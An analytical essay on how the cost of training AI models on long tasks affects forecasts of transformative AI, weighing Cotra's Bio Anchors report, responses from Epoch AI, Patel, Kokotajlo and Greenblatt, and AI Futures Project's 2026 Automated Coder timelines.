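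Counting only successes makes long tasks seem cheaper than they are. Suppose a model always succeeds at one-hour tasks, for 5% of what a person would charge. At 16-hour tasks, it succeeds in half its attempts, also for 5% of the human price, but in the other half it runs until it has used up its budget, which is 20% of that price. Successes cost 5% at both lengths, but someone who needs a 16-hour task done pays for an average of one failure per success, or 25% in all. A developer training a model on these tasks also pays for the failures.

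Giving every attempt the same spending limit causes a related problem. If the limit is $40, a success at a task a person would be paid $100 to do can cost up to 40% of that pay, but a success at a $1,600 task can't cost more than 2.5%. Any long task that needed more computation than the limit allows would be recorded as a failure and left out of the comparison. The long tasks a model does complete are probably ones that suit it, like the third of medium-length tasks at which GPT-5 never failed. The flat ratio is therefore good evidence about work that models already do well, but weak evidence about the tasks a developer would most want to train them on.

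Ord expects running costs to become the larger burden, because he thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs. His figure of 10,000 times more training for the gain from 100 times more running computation comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On the AIME mathematics competition, 100 times more running computation raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord takes the second line to be half as steep, so that matching the first gain requires two hundredfold increases instead of one. (Taken literally, those percentages give a factor closer to 4,000, which shows how sensitive the answer is to small differences in slope.)

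In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees with much of this. When a model can already do a task by thinking for longer, this often seems cheaper than training it further. Reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that no amount of extra computation at run time would have achieved before. But these harder tasks often need more steps, so each use of the model is expensive at first.

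Epoch mainly disagrees about how long the cost stays high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini took about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later.

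Epoch also doubts the slope. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, the charts have few points, and a better training method can change the result. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI may not have tried very hard to make the reinforcement learning stage efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total training cost.

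Cheaper attempts also make practice cheaper. If the tasks at the edge of what models can do become 12 times as long each year, while the cost of an attempt at any given task falls five- to tenfold, then the cost per attempt of practising at the edge grows by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.4 a year. That would explain much of how horizons could grow faster than training budgets. This calculation is optimistic, because many of the savings come from training small models to imitate large ones that can already do the task, and the first model to do a task has none to imitate. Epoch itself warns that such small models tend to be brittle and that benchmarks may exaggerate their abilities.

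### What do developers disclose?

Developers of closed models say little about how long their training attempts are, whether they lengthen them gradually, or whether they train models to hand parts of a job to copies of themselves. A reader of the newsletter Interconnects asked whether companies moving from attempts of 10,000 tokens to a million or more were splitting the work into subtasks because tracking whether the model's reasoning stayed coherent over such long attempts would take too much computation. The newsletter's author replied that he didn't know exactly what the companies were doing. He expected more feedback at intermediate stages, since people who use the models will see and rely on those stages too.

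Outsiders with special access can't publish much more. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about the company's research, and said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A cheap way to train AI systems on long tasks would be that kind of information, so a developer that had one would have good reason to keep it secret.

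## How much does the answer change forecasts of advanced AI?

If a system turns out to cost ten times as much to train, its developer doesn't have to wait ten times as long to afford it. The computation that developers can use is multiplied every year, so a higher cost delays the date by a fixed number of years. If the cost rises by a factor of m and the available computation grows by a factor of g each year, the delay in years is

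log(m) / log(g)

In Cotra's formula, a horizon ten times longer needs ten times the computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, that adds a delay of 1.4 years. If better methods also make each unit of computation three times as productive every year, the combined growth is fifteenfold and the delay falls to 0.85 years. The middle of her medium horizon band is 1,000 times that of her short band, and the median computation for the long band is ten million times that for the short one.

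| Yearly growth | Ten times the cost | 1,000 times | Ten million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold (computation and methods) | 0.85 years | 2.6 years | 6 years |
| Fivefold (computation only) | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 10 years |
| 1.7-fold (no growth in spending) | 4.2 years | 12.5 years | 29 years |

The last row assumes that developers spend the same amount every year. Progress then comes only from cheaper chips and better methods. As Cotra projected in 2020, each doubles what a dollar buys every two and a half years.

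These delays assume that training cost is strictly proportional to task length. If part of the cost is fixed, as in the digit-labelling experiment, the delays are shorter. If the number of practice steps grows as the cube of the length, as in *h1*'s proof about curricula, training on a task ten times longer costs about 1,000 times as much, and the 1,000-fold column applies.

Spending probably can't keep growing at the recent rate. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, Patel argued that training computation can't keep growing so fast beyond this decade because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that can go to training. Suppose developers can just afford one system at the end of 2030, and another would cost 1,000 times as much. If fifteenfold annual growth continued, they could afford the second system in the middle of 2033. If growth fell to 1.7-fold a year,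 they couldn't afford it until 2043. Task length therefore matters most to forecasters who think advanced AI will need more computation than anyone can buy before the slowdown.

### Karnofsky's and Kokotajlo's doubts in 2021

Cotra's report put the chance of transformative AI at over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Karnofsky thought that its treatment of different kinds of task was "definitely erring in a conservative direction", which would make the technology look more expensive and more distant than it was. He suggested, for example, that developers might combine many systems, each already trained for its own job, instead of paying for one enormous training run. But he kept his own forecast close to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the side of caution in such estimates.

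Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, avoided estimating the horizon in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He imagined that computers had suddenly become 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a trillion times, faster in 2016. Five years later, developers would be training systems like GPT-3 with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³. He asked how likely they would be to build transformative AI using only the ideas available in 2020, and thought the answer supported his view that it might arrive soon.

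Training with 10³⁵ FLOP would use slightly more than the median requirement in Cotra's medium band and a thousandth of the median in her long band. Anyone who thinks 10³⁵ FLOP would very probably be enough must therefore give the long band little weight, whatever they believe about feedback loops. But the argument relies on intuitions about what so much computation would achieve. One reviewer complained that Kokotajlo's examples mostly described how much computation would be used and left readers to assume that the results would be impressive. Kokotajlo later reported that at least a few people he had talked to thought there was less than an 80% chance that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough, and he accepted that the benefits of larger models might level off for some reason nobody yet understood.

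### Why Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, brought her median forward by more than a decade.

| Chance of transformative AI | Date given in 2020 | Date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 50% | early to mid-2050s | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

The probability she gave for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She warned that the new numbers were rough and likely to keep changing.

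Her most important reason was that AI might only need to automate most of the work of developing AI to change the world. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. Suppose researchers would need ten years to learn how to build an AI scientist. If AI systems made them ten times faster, they would need only one year, so automating AI research would change the world almost as quickly as automating science.

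This lower bar also shortened the horizon. Developers can train models on a huge amount of programming data, including public code, companies' private code and potentially engineers' keystrokes. Much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and failed experiments. A model might therefore become very good at AI research through training with quick feedback, before it can learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does.

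Cotra still expected that a model practising complex new skills from scratch would need attempts about as long as a person takes to learn them, and she had seen little evidence of a more efficient way. Some people had pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from a couple of hours of play each, as a counterexample. She replied that it spent those hours working out things like which way the paddle moves, which a person grasps in 15 to 60 seconds. She now thought efficient learning could come later, after less efficient models had sped up AI research.

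She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a brain-sized language model would be enough, with a horizon of about one subjective second. The middle of her short-horizon band was 32 seconds, so this cuts the training computation by a factor of 32, which brings the forecast date forward by 2.2 years at fivefold annual growth and 1.3 years at fifteenfold. She didn't expect developers to rely on text prediction alone, but thought any reinforcement learning they added might need far less data. Separately, she found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which makes the forecast date too late by about as much as a horizon ten times too long would.

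The argument for the lower bar holds only if faster researchers make faster progress. One reader objected that computation, more than labour, often limits AI research, and that much recent progress had come from applying fairly simple methods at huge scale. In Tadepalli's formula, progress depends on labour to the power 0.55. As a rough estimate, ten times the labour with no extra computation would make research about 3.5 times as fast, so the ten years of work in Cotra's example would take nearly three years. That is still a large acceleration, but it leaves more time for other obstacles to matter, including the cost of training AI on long tasks.

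### Patel's case for delay

By 2025 the argument had moved from imagined brain-sized models to agents that use a computer. Douglas and Bricken had told Patel that by the end of 2026 they expected agents that could reliably do your taxes, which would include searching your email for receipts, writing to people for missing invoices and filling in the form. In his June essay, Patel gave several reasons to expect this to take longer. An agent might have to work for two hours before anybody could tell whether it had done the job correctly, so each training attempt would be long. He also noted that processing images of the screen takes more computation than processing text, and that computer use has no large collection of recorded examples to learn from, as writing does.

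He offered an even bet on 2028 for an AI that does a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. If training cost were strictly proportional to task length, the resulting delay would be about as long as the gap between his forecast and the two researchers'. Going from five-minute attempts to two-hour ones makes each attempt 24 times as long, which takes two years to offset at fivefold annual growth, or 1.2 years at fifteenfold. But longer attempts probably explain only part of the gap, because he also thought that even simple ideas take years to get working, since two years passed between the releases of GPT-4 and o1.

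In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger thezvi replied that the two-hour wait was avoidable. A trainer can have the AI practise the parts of a tax return and grade each one separately, and clicking buttons and moving through menus are very short tasks that are easy to check. He added that when people work for hours on something, the work can almost always be checked along the way.

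This is convincing for most of a tax return. A trainer can check at once whether the model copied an invoice correctly or found the right form. It is less convincing for a decision such as whether a trip counts as a business expense, because the tax office may not object until years later. Even then, an experienced accountant could grade the decision immediately and would usually be right. Patel's point about long attempts is therefore stronger for work where experts can't judge the intermediate decisions, and taxes are a poor example of such work.

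His main argument was that language models don't learn on the job as people do. An employee becomes more useful over months by noticing mistakes and picking up an employer's preferences, while a language model forgets most of what it learned when a session ends. He gave even odds that an AI would be able to learn any office job as easily as a person does by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that companies were building practice environments to teach models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort would be wasted if models were about to learn like people, so developers' belief that it was necessary suggested that human-like learning was not close.

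Cotra had expected this ability to require long horizons, but later thought it might not have to come first. Kokotajlo gave the same answer in reply to Patel's June essay. He agreed fairly closely with Patel about taxes, but gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected very good AI programmers to speed up the necessary research.

Greenblatt shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for dramatic change, but thought the difference between how models and people learn was one of degree rather than kind. He thought models learn less from each piece of experience and are less reliable at judging whether they have done something well. He expected developers to make up for this with more data and computation, and to automate AI research before models could match the best human learners. He also estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime,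 while developers would soon use 10²⁷ FLOP in a training run, over 3,000 times as much. If a model could learn as much as a person from the same experience and computation, developers would already have enough computation to give it a lifetime of long tasks.

### Does each lengthening get easier?

In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project accepts that long tasks are expensive to practise, but expects each proportional increase in task length to be easier than the last. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years by programming a website, raising money and hiring people, one stage at a time, and changing his plans when something failed. He didn't need a special skill for twenty-year projects. A model that had learned to plan, remember, organise its work and acquire new skills could likewise take on much longer projects without learning much more. The group therefore expects a model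 to need more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both are increases of roughly 100,000-fold.

A small, steady change in the doubling time has a large effect on a forecast. Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 26 months, instead of 40 at a constant rate. The formula gives an infinite length after 40 months, because even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months in total. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the one before, ten of them would take 64 months.

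The evidence so far doesn't settle which view is right. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, as the group's argument predicts, but METR suggested in 2025 that training models to act as agents could also produce a one-time gain. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* takes the opposite view and predicts that growth will slow because of limits on the computation available for training and running models. The two views are partly about different things. Good planning skills would reduce the training a longer task needs, but the model would still have to carry out all the work.

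### Which parts of the 2020 forecast went wrong?

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most of the reasoning in Cotra's forecast held up and that her date was too late mainly because of one input. She had assumed that better methods would make computation about 30% more productive each year, but later estimates put the improvement at about 200%, or a tripling each year. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold improvement and the second a 59,000-fold one. The two differ by a factor of more than 4,000, which is larger than the gap between the midpoints of two neighbouring horizon bands.

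Cotra said she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't directly measure their progress towards it. According to Alexander, methods improve much faster on hard problems at the frontier than on problems researchers have already largely solved.

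Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this made her estimate of total growth far too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When another analyst put the newer figures into an updated version of her model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, the estimated date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

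Alexander doesn't think horizon length was an important source of error. He argues that Cotra's lowest and highest estimates roughly cancelled out, leaving an average close to the result for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days. Removing all her other anchors would barely change the forecast. He also says that the differences between horizons hardly matter when AI has to cross twelve orders of magnitude, but simple arithmetic suggests that they do matter. The table starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and shows when developers would reach the median training compute for each band if compute grew at a constant rate.

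| Yearly growth | Short band | Medium band | Long band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 2034 | 2041 | 2047 |
| 10.7-fold | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |

Correcting the growth rate moves the medium-band forecast about ten years earlier. Switching from the short band to the long one adds about 13 years at the slower growth rate and seven at the faster one, so the two effects are similar in size. The horizon caused little error in Cotra's forecast because she spread her probability across the whole range. A forecaster who had confidently chosen one end could have been wrong by many years. Faster growth has since made the choice matter less, though a slowdown after 2030 would make it matter more again.

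Alexander also says that we can rule out Cotra's shortest horizon, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and still aren't as generally capable as people. He confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon. A model trained mostly on feedback at every word might still do a job that takes a person a day. Cotra's short band also has a median training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of the training runs Greenblatt described in 2025. Even allowing for better methods, existing systems are not a clear test of it.

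### Task length in the August 2026 model

AI Futures Project now forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His August forecast was slightly earlier still, assuming that only technical difficulty slows AI development.

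Cotra started with a horizon and calculated how much computation training would take, whereas the original version of the group's model started with the growth of computation, adjusted for better methods, and used it to estimate how quickly METR's time horizon would lengthen. The Automated Coder would arrive when the horizon reached a chosen length. This approach doesn't require knowing how many attempts a long task needs, because METR's measurements already include the effects of whatever training developers used.

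But forecasters still have to choose the length. The group says in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it doesn't know which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In 2025, an expert who helped with an earlier forecast gave a range of 16 to 4,000 hours. That is a factor of 250, or eight doublings, which would take nearly three years at the rate METR measured from 2023 to January 2026. The group's own forecaster allowed for as much as 1,200 years, because he doubted that METR's tasks were a good guide to real work. The time horizon also depends on the type of task and how often the AI has to succeed. In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of that year AI would succeed half the time at some easily checked programming jobs that take people years or decades. For 90% success, he expected the limit to be closer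 to hours or days.

For these reasons, time horizon is now only one of three methods in the August model. AI Futures Project gives most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and also uses those companies' revenue. In the simplest version of the speed-up method, forecasters subtract one from the current speed-up and assume the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028.

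This calculation doesn't use task length, but its starting point is uncertain. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, which people may overestimate. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method made the figure too low. Starting from 1.2 would make the forecast date about a year later. Kokotajlo found it somewhat reassuring that the three methods gave similar dates, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the same few people chose the inputs for all three.

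Long tasks could still delay the milestone in the speed-up method. Suppose AI does every programming task that takes up to a week, and people still do the longer ones. Engineers would become much faster at first, but the remaining work would limit further gains. If that work took up a tenth of their time before AI, they could never become more than ten times as fast overall, so the speed-up would never reach 20. The full model accounts for this with an estimate of how many coding tasks will remain too hard for AI after it can do most of the others.
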